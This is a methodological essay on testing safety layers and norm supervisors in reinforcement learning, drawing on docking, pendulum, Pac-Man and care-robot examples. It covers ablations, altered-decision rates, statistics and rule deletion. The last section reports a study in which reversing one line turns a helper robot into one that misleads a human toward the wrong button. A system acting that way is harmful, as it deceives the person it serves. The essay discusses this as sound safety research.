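Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether agents come to depend on a safety layer. Run-time assurance is an engineering term for a component that monitors a controller's commands and overrides unsafe ones, much like a post-shield. The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off.

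In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The layer enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches. Some layers switch to a backup controller at the last moment, and others make the smallest correction that keeps the spacecraft safe. One version of each type uses safety limits calculated in advance, and the other simulates the backup controller's path during flight.

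Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its success and reward drop significantly when the layer is off. They conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, that chance in training determines which ones do, and that dependence is less common if the agent loses points whenever the layer intervenes. In one set-up, agents that had trained with the layer succeeded at docking in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off.

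This result is not clear evidence that the agents learnt to depend on the layer, because agents that had trained without one also fell from 73% to 27% in the same test. Those agents cannot have learnt to rely on something they had never encountered. Their training included no penalty for speeding, so they probably approached too fast, and the layer slowed them down. A drop in performance shows that the agent needs the layer, but only the two-by-two comparison shows whether training with the layer created that need.

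The table below gives success rates from the paper's appendix, with the layer on and then off, for two-dimensional docking with the PPO training algorithm. *D* is in percentage points, for agents trained with the layer but without penalties for triggering it.

| Type of layer | Trained without layer | Trained with layer | D | Trained with layer and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, limits set in advance | 60% → 47% | 85% → 83% | −10 | 88% → 89% |
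| Backup controller, simulated | 73% → 27% | 92% → 34% | 11 | 73% → 46% |
| Smallest correction, limits set in advance | 61% → 37% | 96% → 23% | 49 | 93% → 80% |
| Smallest correction, simulated | 49% → 20% | 96% → 19% | 48 | 95% → 77% |

The layer-off figures for agents that trained without a layer should be roughly equal, because these agents never had one, but they range from 20% to 47%. Groups of ten agents can evidently differ by that much through chance in training, so a *D* of 10 or 11 points means little. The two values near 50 are harder to attribute to chance. Both smallest-correction layers corrected 88% of the commands from agents that trained without penalties, so these agents presumably got little practice in flying a safe approach themselves.

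Agents can also depend on the layer for safety even when their success rate barely changes without it. In the first row, agents that trained with the layer still docked almost as often when it was off, but they broke the speed limit in 155 of 230 steps on average. Agents that had also received penalties broke it in about one step in 700.

The pendulum task is a clearer example of training making agents depend on the layer. PPO agents trained without a layer kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps whether the layer was on or off. For another group, whenever the layer intervened, the training record stored the layer's command in place of the agent's. Those agents lasted 200 steps with the layer on but only 65 with it off. Removing the layer did not shorten the first group's runs, so the second group's whole loss comes from its training.

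Two of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. Hamilton and colleagues infer that only some agents in each group became dependent on the layer, because the standard deviation of the results rises when the layer is off. But when each result is either success or failure, the standard deviation is determined by the success rate *p* as √(p(1 − p)). A rate of 34% gives 0.47 even if all ten agents are identical. Results for each agent would show whether only some became dependent. Hamilton and colleagues also report less dependence with a second algorithm, SAC, but the SAC agents rarely managed to dock at all, so their success rate could not fall much.

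Removing the layer can also show that it is faulty. In three-dimensional docking, one group of agents trained without a layer but with penalties for speeding succeeded in 80% of tests. When the researchers switched on the simulated smallest-correction layer, it intervened at every step and the success rate fell to 3%.

### Removing the layer and retraining

Some papers remove the layer and retrain the agent from scratch. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, seem to have done this with agents that balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. The agent chooses a command and how long to hold it before the next update, since longer intervals reduce communication. If the layer predicts that the machine will tilt too far, it substitutes a backup command with the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points.

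Without the override and the penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the drone. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the layer is essential. But they again compare *Y(1,1)* with *Y(0,0)*, which changes the penalty too, so the comparison can't show whether the trained agents still needed the layer.

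Once the cart agents were trained, the layer overrode only 0.04% of their decisions, or one in 2,500. Overrides that rare can hardly account for an interval nearly twice as long, so most of the benefit probably came from training.

In normal tests of a more complex drone, the layer never intervened, so switching it off in the finished agent would have changed nothing. Yet an agent trained without the layer or its penalty tilted about twice as much, with a similar interval between updates. The difference must come from training or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the researchers used only one training run for each version. Ablating the finished agent and retraining without the layer can therefore give opposite answers, so a report should make clear which one it describes.

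The policy's inputs include a flag for whether the layer intervened at the previous decision. If someone repeats the test on the finished agents with the layer removed, the flag should read "no intervention", because a missing or random value would disturb the policy for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### Rules that exist only in training

In some systems, the rules shape the policy through penalties but are not enforced afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the Pac-Man supervisor this way and calls the method norm-guided learning. The agent receives a penalty whenever the supervisor can prove that the chosen move breaks a norm, but the supervisor no longer filters moves.

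The agent learns separate value estimates for the game score and for compliance. It can combine them in a weighted sum, or put compliance first and consider the score only among sufficiently compliant moves. In a simplified game, both methods led to the same policy, and the size of the penalty did not affect whether the approach worked.

A tester could make the finished agent ignore its compliance estimates, but this would not recreate an agent trained without the rule. The agent learnt its score estimates while mostly avoiding violations, so they may also reflect the rule.

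Normative restraining bolts use penalties for rules that unfold over time. The designer describes each violation in a temporal logic, and software turns the description into a small automaton, a device that keeps track of which obligations are pending. Suppose the care robot must call a nurse before it leaves a room where a resident has asked for help. The automaton notes the request, and the robot loses points if it leaves without calling. In general, the reward becomes

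R′ = R − (the sum of rᵢ over all norms i violated at this step),

where *R* is the ordinary reward and *rᵢ* is the penalty for norm *i*. An earlier method rewarded compliance instead, which could encourage an agent to prolong its run and collect rewards even when the norm did not apply.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend the bolts to neural networks and again test them on Pac-Man. They find the penalties by trying different values and choosing a policy that balances the norms and the game well. A strict ranking of norms can fail in a risky environment, because the agent may give up on its task and all its other duties to slightly reduce the chance of breaking the top norm.

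Restraining bolts have no layer to switch off, although the automata and the labelling function that supplies their facts still run after training, because the automata's states are part of the policy's input. Resetting the automata would erase the care robot's record that a resident had asked for help, but it would not remove the norm, because any behaviour learnt from the penalties would remain in the network.

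The tester therefore has to compare separately trained agents. For restraining bolts, a good control group keeps the automata and their inputs but sets every penalty to zero. The two groups then have the same information and networks of the same size, and differ only in whether violations are penalized.

In such a comparison, the number of training runs matters more than the number of test rounds. Suppose a tester trains ten care robots with the penalty and ten without, and runs each for 200 rounds. The robots with the penalty enter an occupied bathroom in four rounds on average, with a standard deviation of three between robots. The others average 17 rounds, with a standard deviation of eight. The difference is 13 rounds, with a margin of error of about six. Treating all 4,000 rounds as independent would give a margin of less than three, which is too small because the same chance effects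 of training influence all of a robot's rounds.

The comparison also has to be fair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, they found that some researchers had given the safe agents easier starting positions or tuned the settings only for their own method. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences. Tuning is a particular concern with restraining bolts, because the search for good penalties may produce many candidate policies. If the tester picks the best of 50 agents trained with penalties and compares it with a single agent trained without them, some of the difference will come from the selection.

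Separately trained networks differ in more than the penalty, so even a fair comparison of this kind is evidence about the training method, not about a finished agent's individual decisions.

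## Counting the decisions the layer alters

Comparing whole runs shows how much the rule layer changes the results, but not which decisions it changes. The tester can find those decisions by keeping the layer on and recording at each step what the base policy would have done without it. This gives the alteration rate without a second set of runs.

### What to record at each step

The log needs three entries per step: the action the base policy would choose if every action were allowed, the set of actions the layer permits, and the action the agent takes. The layer has altered a decision if the first and last entries differ.

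The permitted set helps explain the difference. If the base policy's choice was permitted but the robot did something else, the rules were not the cause. For example, a default action may have taken over because the camera feed dropped out. If the choice was forbidden and the robot did it anyway, either the layer failed to block it or no available action complied with the rules.

A post-shield's log can include the action the agent chose before the rule layer changed it. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so its log doesn't show which choices the layer altered. The tester also has to compute what the agent would have chosen without the filter.

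The Pac-Man supervisor also filters moves before the choice, and Neufeld and colleagues published no count of altered moves. They could have counted them easily, because the policy estimates a value for each of at most five moves. Suppose it gives north 8.2, west 7.9 and stop 3.0, but north is forbidden because Pac-Man would eat a ghost. The supervisor then changes the decision from north to west, the best permitted move. If only west were forbidden, the rule would fire, but Pac-Man would go north with or without it.

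The extra query must not disturb the agent, so if the policy updates a memory each time it runs, the tester should query a copy. If the policy takes the permitted set as an input, the tester should give the copy a set that contains every action. The tester should also break ties in a fixed order, or the log will record alterations where the policy only picked the other of two equally good actions.

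A layer may change commands such as speeds and steering angles by tiny amounts. A count treats a correction of a hundredth of a degree like a full reversal, so the tester should set a minimum size for an alteration and report the average size too. Some layers change almost every command. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes one that scales the agent's whole range of commands down to fit the permitted range. If a robot can steer up to 30 degrees either way and the layer permits only 10, a command of 6 degrees becomes 2, although 6 was permitted. For such a layer, counting the agent's original commands that fell outside the permitted range is more informative.

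### Policies that choose at random

Many policies give each action a probability and then draw one. For these, no single action is "what the policy would have done", but the tester can compute the blocked probability, which is the total probability that the policy gives to forbidden actions:

B(s) = sum of π(a|s) over all forbidden actions a.

Suppose the care robot would continue along the corridor with probability 0.5, turn into an empty bedroom with probability 0.3 and enter an occupied bathroom with probability 0.2. The blocked probability is 0.2. A pre-shield removes the bathroom and scales up the other two probabilities so that they again add up to one:

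π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / (1 − B(s)) for permitted actions, and 0 for forbidden ones.

The robot now continues with probability 0.625 and turns into the bedroom with probability 0.375.

A standard measure of how far apart two such policies are is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. The forbidden actions lose a total probability of *B*, and the permitted ones gain the same amount, so

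½ × sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| = ½ (B + B) = B.

In the example, this is half of 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075, or 0.2. The result also holds for a post-shield that replaces forbidden proposals with a permitted action such as braking. It requires only that at least one action is permitted and that the layer leaves permitted proposals unchanged.

The total variation distance is also the lowest possible probability that a draw from one policy differs from a draw from the other. If the tester draws separately from the two policies in the example, the actions will differ 57.5% of the time, mostly because of chance. Using the same random number for both draws reduces this to 32.5%, which is still above the minimum. Scaling up the probabilities shifts the boundaries between actions, so some random numbers that used to select "bedroom" now select "corridor".

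The solution is to draw from the unfiltered policy first, keep the action if it is permitted, and otherwise draw again from the permitted actions. This produces exactly the filtered probabilities and changes the decision 20% of the time.

The tester can average the blocked probability over all steps instead of counting altered decisions. Both methods estimate the same rate, but the average is less noisy. If the blocked probability is 1% at each of 100 steps, the count will be zero in more than a third of runs, while the average will always be 1%.

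### From counts to rates

Suppose the care robot's log contains 10,000 decisions. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Decision altered | Decision unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule fired | 180 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| No rule fired | 0 | 8,800 | 8,800 |

The firing rate is 12%, the alteration rate is 1.8%, and 15% of the firings changed what the robot did. Saying the rules were "active in 12% of decisions" would be true, but a reader could easily think they changed 12% of decisions. The zero is also worth checking, because any other number there would point to a default action or a logging error.

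If the decisions were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would be about 1.6% to 2.1% for the alteration rate and 13% to 17% for the share of firings that mattered. The Wilson interval works better than the usual formula for rates near zero.

But decisions in the same delivery round are not independent, because the robot meets the same residents and closed doors for minutes at a time. If the log covers 100 rounds of 100 decisions, the 180 alterations might come from 90 rounds with two each, or from three rounds with 60 each. The rate is the same, but in the second case it depends on three unusual rounds, and another 100 rounds might give a very different figure.

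Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of decisions per round and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions in the same round. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 5.95. The 10,000 decisions are then worth only about 1,700 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1.2% to 2.4%.

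The tester can find the interval without estimating *ρ*. A program can draw 100 rounds at random from the log, allowing repeats, and recompute the rate. It does this a few thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

When rounds differ in length, the report should also state how it averages across them. Suppose one round has five alterations in 10 decisions and another has five in 990. Pooling all the decisions gives a rate of 1%, but averaging the two rounds' rates gives about 25%.

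Even if a log shows no alterations, the layer may still alter some decisions. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, zero alterations in 3,000 independent decisions rule out a rate above about 0.1%. At that rate, the layer would alter about ten decisions a week in a robot that makes 10,000. If the 3,000 decisions come from only 30 rounds, it is safer to apply the rule to rounds, and up to about 10% of rounds could then contain an alteration.

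How often the rules fired also matters. If they fired 400 times without changing anything, the policy's own choices probably match the rules in the situations the test covered. If they never fired, the test provides no evidence of how the policy behaves when they apply.

### One conflict can produce many alterations

The alteration rate is based on one-step comparisons. At each state the robot reaches, the tester compares the action the base policy would take with the action the layer allows. The robot then takes the allowed action, and the next comparison starts from the resulting state.

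Comparing a run with the layer on to a run with it off, step by step, does not give the number of decisions the layer altered. Suppose the layer makes the robot wait for two steps at a door and never intervenes again. From then on, the robot is two steps behind the robot in the other run, so at step 50 one may be turning left while the other is already unloading towels. Most of the later actions may differ, although the layer altered only two decisions. Comparing whole runs is suitable for measuring differences in outcomes such as violations and deliveries.

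The one-step count also has a weakness because the layer affects which states the robot reaches. A blocked robot may stay where it is, propose the same action and be blocked again.

This probably happened in one of the Pac-Man experiments. Neufeld and colleagues tried to stop the "hungry" agent from eating ghosts by also forbidding it to eat power pellets, a set of rules they called "cautious". Pac-Man can win without power pellets, because only the ordinary food counts. The agent ate no ghosts under these rules, but it won only 13.9% of its games, compared with 90.7% when only eating ghosts was forbidden, and its average score fell from 1,210 to 28.

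Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The forbidden cells created four new dead ends where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The supervisor also removed the policy's best move when it led towards a power pellet, and the second-best move was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then stayed put until the ghosts' movements changed the policy's ranking of moves or a ghost caught him.

If Pac-Man stands still for 40 moves in a game of 200, the log shows an alteration rate of at least 20%, even though the policy and the rule disagreed only once. The study does not include such a count, but logs of these games would very likely contain long series of identical vetoes.

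A tester can deal with this by counting conflicts as well as altered decisions. A conflict is a run of consecutive steps in which the same rule blocks the same proposal. If the care robot's 180 altered decisions belong to 45 conflicts, each conflict lasted four steps on average. If they belong to three, the average is 60 steps, which means the robot was getting stuck, and the tester should look at those three places in the log.

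A high alteration rate can also mean a rule is too broad. In a related test, which protected only the blue ghost, the researchers closed risky cells only when a ghost was nearby. Pac-Man won 90.1% of those games, compared with 89.3% without the extra rule. In an "over-cautious" version, they closed whole regions around the power pellets, including the food there, so Pac-Man could not win. He ate no ghosts in that version either, so the violation count alone would not have revealed the problem.

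### The same safety limits can give very different rates

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often report an intervention rate. Krasowski and colleagues measured it for a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used several learning algorithms, trained ten agents per set-up, and tested each agent with the type of layer it had trained with. All the layers used the same set of safe states but replaced unsafe commands differently. One picked a random safe command, another handed over to a fail-safe controller, and a third chose the safe command nearest to the agent's own.

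The table shows the share of steps at which the layer changed the command, for agents that received no penalty when this happened.

| Learning algorithm | Random safe command | Fail-safe controller | Nearest safe command |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous commands | 23% | 27% | 47% |
| PPO, fixed list of commands | 2% | 41% | 46% |
| TD3 | 12% | 5% | 26% |
| SAC | 5% | 17% | 52% |

No agent in the table violated the safety limits, but correction rates range from 2% to 52%. Replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one has the highest rate with every algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues found that this method often leaves the system at the edge of the safe region, where fewer commands are safe at the next step, so the drone tends to need another correction. Because each agent trained with its own layer, the table can't separate this effect from differences in what the agents learnt.

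Deducting reward for each intervention during training sometimes lowered the intervention rate a great deal. With the fail-safe controller and a fixed list of commands, the rate fell from 41% to 1%. With TD3 and the same controller, it was 5% with or without the penalty. A low rate may therefore mean that the policy has learnt to stay within the limits, not that the layer is lenient.

The rate also doesn't measure how many violations the layer prevents. PPO agents that chose from the fixed list and trained without a layer committed no violations in the final tests, while a fail-safe controller replaced 41% of the commands from comparable agents. The two groups trained separately, so this isn't an ablation, but it shows that a policy can be safe in this task without interventions.

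The benchmark also uses "intervention rate" for a second measure, which applies to layers that restrict the choice in advance. Krasowski and colleagues divide the average size of the permitted range during a run by its size when the drone hovers at its target. This measures how much freedom the agent has, not how often it would have chosen a forbidden action. By this definition, more freedom should give a higher ratio, but the agents with the worst rewards have the highest values, so the published figures may be one minus the ratio. Either way, they are not comparable with the rates in the table.

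### Alterations that prevent nothing

Some alterations block actions that would have done no harm. To count the useful ones, the tester has to ask what would have happened without each alteration.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have occurred without it. Their shield, Aegis, compares the neural network's command *c* with the command *K* of a simple linear controller. If the two differ by more than a threshold *λ*, the shield uses *K*. A search program chooses the threshold by minimising

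log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1),

where *V* is the number of violations, *N* the number of necessary interventions and *I* the number of all interventions. The formula therefore favours thresholds that prevent violations without many needless interventions.

Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a car near the middle of its lane. They compared it with VRL, an older shield, and with two weakened versions of Aegis. One skipped the step that refines the linear controller until it passes a safety check, and the other used random thresholds. The figures below are averages per 1,000 runs.

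| Shield | Violations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 0 |
| Aegis | 0 | 313 |
| VRL | 0 | 473 |
| Aegis with unrefined controller | 43 | 390 |
| Aegis with random thresholds | 117 | 642 |

The version with random thresholds intervened about twice as often as the full version and still allowed 117 violations, more than the neural network produced without a shield. Using the number of interventions to measure protection would therefore rank the worst shield first.

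Shi and colleagues explain that a low threshold causes needless interventions, while a high one lets unsafe commands through. This doesn't fully explain why using the shield was worse than having no shield. One possible reason is that the safety check covers the linear controller only from certain starting states, so a badly timed switch may hand over control in a state from which the linear controller can't recover but the neural network could have.

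Rare interventions can also have large effects. Aegis intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, changing about one command in 16,000. Yet the systems took an average of 23.6 steps to settle into a steady state with the shield, compared with 13.3 without it.

In a simulator, a tester can check whether an intervention was necessary by restoring the state saved just before it, letting the policy's own command through and watching what happens. The result depends on whether the layer is turned back on after that command. If it is, the test isolates a single decision, but the layer may correct the error at the next step and make the first intervention look unnecessary. If the layer stays off, a violation 200 steps later may be unrelated to that command. A report should state which method was used and how many steps the simulation ran after the command.

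The number of necessary interventions can differ from the number of violations without the shield. Shi and colleagues point out that an intervention puts the system on a new path, which may avoid the original danger but lead to others.

The shield must intervene at least once in every run it saves from a violation, because a run without interventions is identical to an unshielded run with the same start and the same random events. In one of the pendulum tasks, the unshielded policy had 166 violations in 1,000 runs, and Aegis eliminated them all with 120 interventions. Different random starts could hardly explain such a large gap, so the count may include several violations from some runs. Readers can make the same check on any published test that reports both violations and interventions.

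### Changing as few decisions as possible

Most rule layers act only when the next action would break a rule, even if an earlier change would have avoided the conflict. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) propose a system that computes an emergency plan for the next several steps when the policy is about to violate a norm. They call the resulting change to the policy's decisions a policy fix.

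Suppose the care robot's shortest route to the linen store runs through a bathroom with two doors, and someone is inside. A layer that checks one step at a time stops the robot at the first door and may block 30 proposals to enter before the person leaves. A policy fix might change only the decision at the previous junction, sending the robot down the other corridor, where its own policy leads it to the store.

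In its simplest form, the problem is to choose actions *a₁* to *aₕ* for the next *h* steps that minimise

the number of steps t at which aₜ ≠ π(sₜ),

considering only plans that violate no norm. If every plan violates something, the system looks for the one whose violations cost least. Adam and Eiter use answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for the best one. Their system extends the planning horizon gradually and takes account of how the policy ranks the available actions.

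This ranking matters because the plan with the fewest changes isn't always the one the policy would rate highest. A detour to the far end of the building changes one decision but may take longer than two small changes. A tester who compares two such systems should therefore report both the number of changed decisions and the loss in reward.

Neufeld and colleagues describe limits of policy fixes in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. The planner needs an abstract model of the environment to predict where each action leads. It also handles only maintenance obligations, which require something to remain true until a deadline, such as staying out of a room until the resident has left. It can't handle a duty to do something by a deadline, such as calling a nurse before leaving. Adam and Eiter's original version worked with policies that store their values in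 a table, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues later applied the idea to neural networks.

To count alterations in such a system, the tester should compare every step of the plan with what the base policy would have chosen in that state. If the system takes control for ten steps but only the first differs from the policy's choice, it has altered one decision.

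## Removing, adding or reversing single rules

Switching off the whole layer measures only the combined effect of its rules. Suppose the care robot has 12 rules, and turning the layer on cuts violations from 40 to 5 per 200 rounds. One rule might account for the whole improvement while the other 11 do nothing. A log of the rule behind each veto helps narrow this down, but it can't show whether another rule would have blocked the same act. To find out what one rule contributes, the tester has to change that rule and keep everything else the same.

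### Deleting one rule at a time

The tester first runs the agent with the full norm base, then deletes one rule and repeats the runs with the same frozen policy, starting states and random seeds. The tester does this for every rule, restoring each one before deleting the next. A norm base of 12 rules therefore takes 13 sets of runs, one with all the rules and one for each deletion.

A norm base also contains definitions, and deleting a definition is a different test from deleting a norm. For example, if the tester deletes the definition that links moving north to eating a ghost, the ban on eating ghosts stays in the norm base but no longer stops Pac-Man from moving north. The tester should delete norms and definitions in separate rounds, and check each time whether any remaining priority refers to the deleted rule.

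The tester should count every version's violations against the full norm base. If the tester counts only violations of the rules in force, deleting a rule removes its violations from the count by definition, and the agent may seem to improve.

A table with a row for each deletion and a column for each kind of failure shows differences that a single safety score would hide. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) reports the effects of removing components from a care-coordination system this way. Removing the policy gate led to five inadmissible calls and bypassed all three required hand-offs to a person. Removing the version checks let two outdated updates through, and removing one of the memory stores caused a duplicated location check.

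When an agent has hundreds of rules, it is quicker to test them in groups first than one at a time. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) tested a language-model planner whose safety rules came from two sources. The hazardous action rate was 11.0% with only the rules that software had extracted from documents, and 1.0% with only the handwritten common-sense rules. The handwritten rules evidently prevented more hazardous actions in these tests, so a tester would split that group first.

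### Pac-Man with different rules

The ban on eating ghosts in Pac-Man consists of two rules, one for the blue ghost and one for the orange. Neufeld and colleagues deleted the orange rule and called the result "vegetarian". They also tested adding rules. The table shows their results for the "hungry" policy, with ghosts eaten per 1,000 games.

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts | Orange ghosts |
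|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Both bans | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Blue ban only | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Blue ban and "avoid danger" | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 | 810 |
| Both bans, lifted after the first violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 48 | 49 |

Removing the orange ban raises the number of orange ghosts Pac-Man eats per thousand games from 20 to 790. The average score rises by 134 points, as expected when slightly fewer wins partly offset the extra ghost bonuses.

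Removing the orange ban also reduces the number of blue ghosts eaten from 23 to zero, although the researchers left the blue ban in place. When Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts, he can now always escape without breaking a rule, because he may eat the orange one. The orange ban therefore made the blue ban harder to keep, and a tester who looked only at orange ghosts would have missed this.

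Neufeld and colleagues added the "avoid danger" rule after earlier tests with less training, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games under the blue ban. They found two ways this could happen. A scared ghost could corner him in a dead end, or he and the ghost could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. In the second case, the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids it. The new rule keeps Pac-Man away from the risky places when a ghost is near, and he ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games.

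That is hardly evidence that the rule works, because a single violation in 200 games would fall in the first hundred half the time even if the rule had no effect. In the larger tests, a better-trained policy ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games with or without the rule, and the differences in score and wins are small enough to be chance. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the better policy stays out of the dead end because there is no food there.

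They keep the rule as extra security, which seems reasonable, since 1,000 clean games can't rule out a violation every few hundred games. But because the rule is for rare situations, it would be better to test it by starting games in those situations, for example with Pac-Man on one side of a power pellet and the blue ghost on the other. A few dozen such starts would probably reveal more than thousands of ordinary games.

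### Counting violations and counting harm

The last row of the table shows the effect of an exception. Both bans apply at first, but once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, he may eat as many as he likes for the rest of the game. Neufeld and colleagues call this "all-or-nothing". In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, and 55 of these were violations. The other 42 were allowed because he had already eaten a ghost in the same game.

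In a narrower version, the first violation lifts the ban only for ghosts of the same colour. With this rule, the agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. The broader exception led to about as many violations, but the agent ate 29 more ghosts. A report on a changed norm base should give both counts, because an exception can permit harm without reducing it.

Under the plain ban, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts, each of them a violation. With the exception added, it ate 97, of which 55 were violations. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase in violations to further learning, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The increase in ghosts eaten is too large to be due to chance, and most of it follows directly from the exception.

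Some rules affect neither count. Neufeld and colleagues also added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so standing still. This is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which applies only when the agent has broken another rule or can't avoid breaking it. They tested it by replaying a recorded situation in which no move complied with the ban. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving east or west would break two rules instead of one. This effect would not have appeared in the total number of ghosts eaten.

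Adding rules can also make an agent less safe. *REINS* (2026) describes a driving planner that normally selects only the rules relevant to the current traffic situation. When the researchers applied all the rules in every situation, collision rates rose by 22% to 43%, which they attribute to conflicting constraints. Each of those rules might look useful when tested alone.

### Rules that hide or revive each other

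Deleting single rules works best when the rules cover different acts. Suppose rule A forbids the care robot from entering an occupied bathroom, and rule B forbids it from entering any room where someone is undressed. In 30 recorded situations, the base policy proposes an entry that at least one of the rules forbids. Both rules forbid the entry in 24 of these situations, only A in four, and only B in two.

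| Rules in force | Entries blocked |
|---|---|
| A and B | 30 |
| A only | 28 |
| B only | 26 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting rule B lets two entries through and deleting rule A lets four through, so the rules seem to account for six of the 30 blocked entries. The other 24 stay blocked in both tests because the remaining rule also blocks them. If the two rules overlapped completely, both would look useless, and a designer who removed both on that evidence would lose all the protection.

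Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), examined rules that determine who may use which files in a computer system. One set, based on those of a real digital library, had 13 policies, including two identical single-rule policies. Removing one of these two rules changed no decision, so their tool didn't generate a test for it.

Deleting rules in pairs exposes this kind of overlap, but 20 rules make 190 pairs. The tester can save time by testing only pairs of rules that fired in the same situation. Starting with no rules and adding one at a time can also reveal it. In the example, A blocks 28 entries when added to an empty norm base but only four when B is already there. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one is misleading.

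Deleting a rule from a plain list of bans can only give the agent more freedom, but in a defeasible system, deleting a rule that serves as an exception can take freedom away. Suppose rule A has an exception that lets the robot enter if the person inside calls for help. If the tester deletes the exception, A applies even then, and the robot waits outside while a resident lies on the floor. The number of forbidden entries falls, so a tester who counts only those would conclude that the norm base is better without the exception.

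Deleting A instead makes the exception look useless. Neufeld and colleagues write their exceptions as *defeaters*, which can prevent a conclusion but can't support one (*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, 2012). Without A there is no conclusion to prevent, and the robot may enter whether or not anyone calls. To see what the exception does, the tester needs to try all four combinations of A and the exception being present or absent, each with and without a call for help.

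Rules can interact through the logic, as in this example, or through the agent's behaviour, as when the orange ban drove Pac-Man into traps. To separate these effects, the tester can first run the original and the changed norm base on the same recorded situations, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from the logic. Full runs then show how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Reversing a rule

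Deleting a rule has little effect if the policy already does what the rule requires. A reversed rule requires the opposite, so it can change even a compliant agent's behaviour. If the supervisor required Pac-Man to eat scared ghosts within reach, the "safe" policy, which normally avoids them, would have to eat them too.

The best-known demonstration is by Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A small humanoid robot helped a second robot, which stood in for a human, to choose between two buttons on the floor. Only the helper knew which button was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. Its Ethical Layer predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five actions and scored each outcome as follows:

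q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The layer calculated this score separately for the human (*qₕ*) and the helper (*qₑ*), and one line of code combined them into a total. The researchers tried three versions of that line:

- ethical: q = qₕ
- competitive: q = qₑ
- aggressive: q = −qₕ

The layer imposed the action with the highest total, again only if the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

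Suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart and the human is walking towards the wrong one. If the helper does nothing, the human ends up at *d* = 0 and scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. If the helper points to the correct button, the human is predicted to go there, so *d* = 1.5 and the score is almost exactly 1. The difference is 0.92, well above the threshold, so the ethical version points. With the minus sign, the same two outcomes score −0.08 and −1, so doing nothing scores higher for the aggressive version.

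The observed behaviour was as follows.

| Version | Human starts towards the correct button | Human starts towards the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Helper does nothing, and the human reaches the correct button | Helper points to the correct button, and the human switches to it |
| Competitive | Helper goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Helper goes to the correct button, and the human reaches the wrong one |
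| Aggressive | Helper points to the wrong button, and the human switches to it | Helper does nothing, and the human reaches the wrong button |

With the line deleted, all five actions would get the same total, so the difference would be zero and the robot would stand still. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test this. The ethical robot also stands still when the human starts towards the correct button, so deleting the line would not visibly change its behaviour in that case. Reversing the line does, because the aggressive robot sends the human to the wrong button.

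Deleting this line would show that the robot needs it in order to help. Reversing it also shows that the line determines whether the robot helps or harms, and that the rest of the system works for either purpose. The modules that predict the human's path are the same in all three versions. Vanderelst and Winfield see a security risk here, since anyone who can change the line can turn the robot against its user. They doubt that designers should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

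The paper plots three repetitions of each of its six conditions, too few to measure how reliable the behaviour is. The researchers also programmed the "human" to follow the helper's pointing. A real person might stop trusting the robot after losing once, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a robot with a reversed rule could do.

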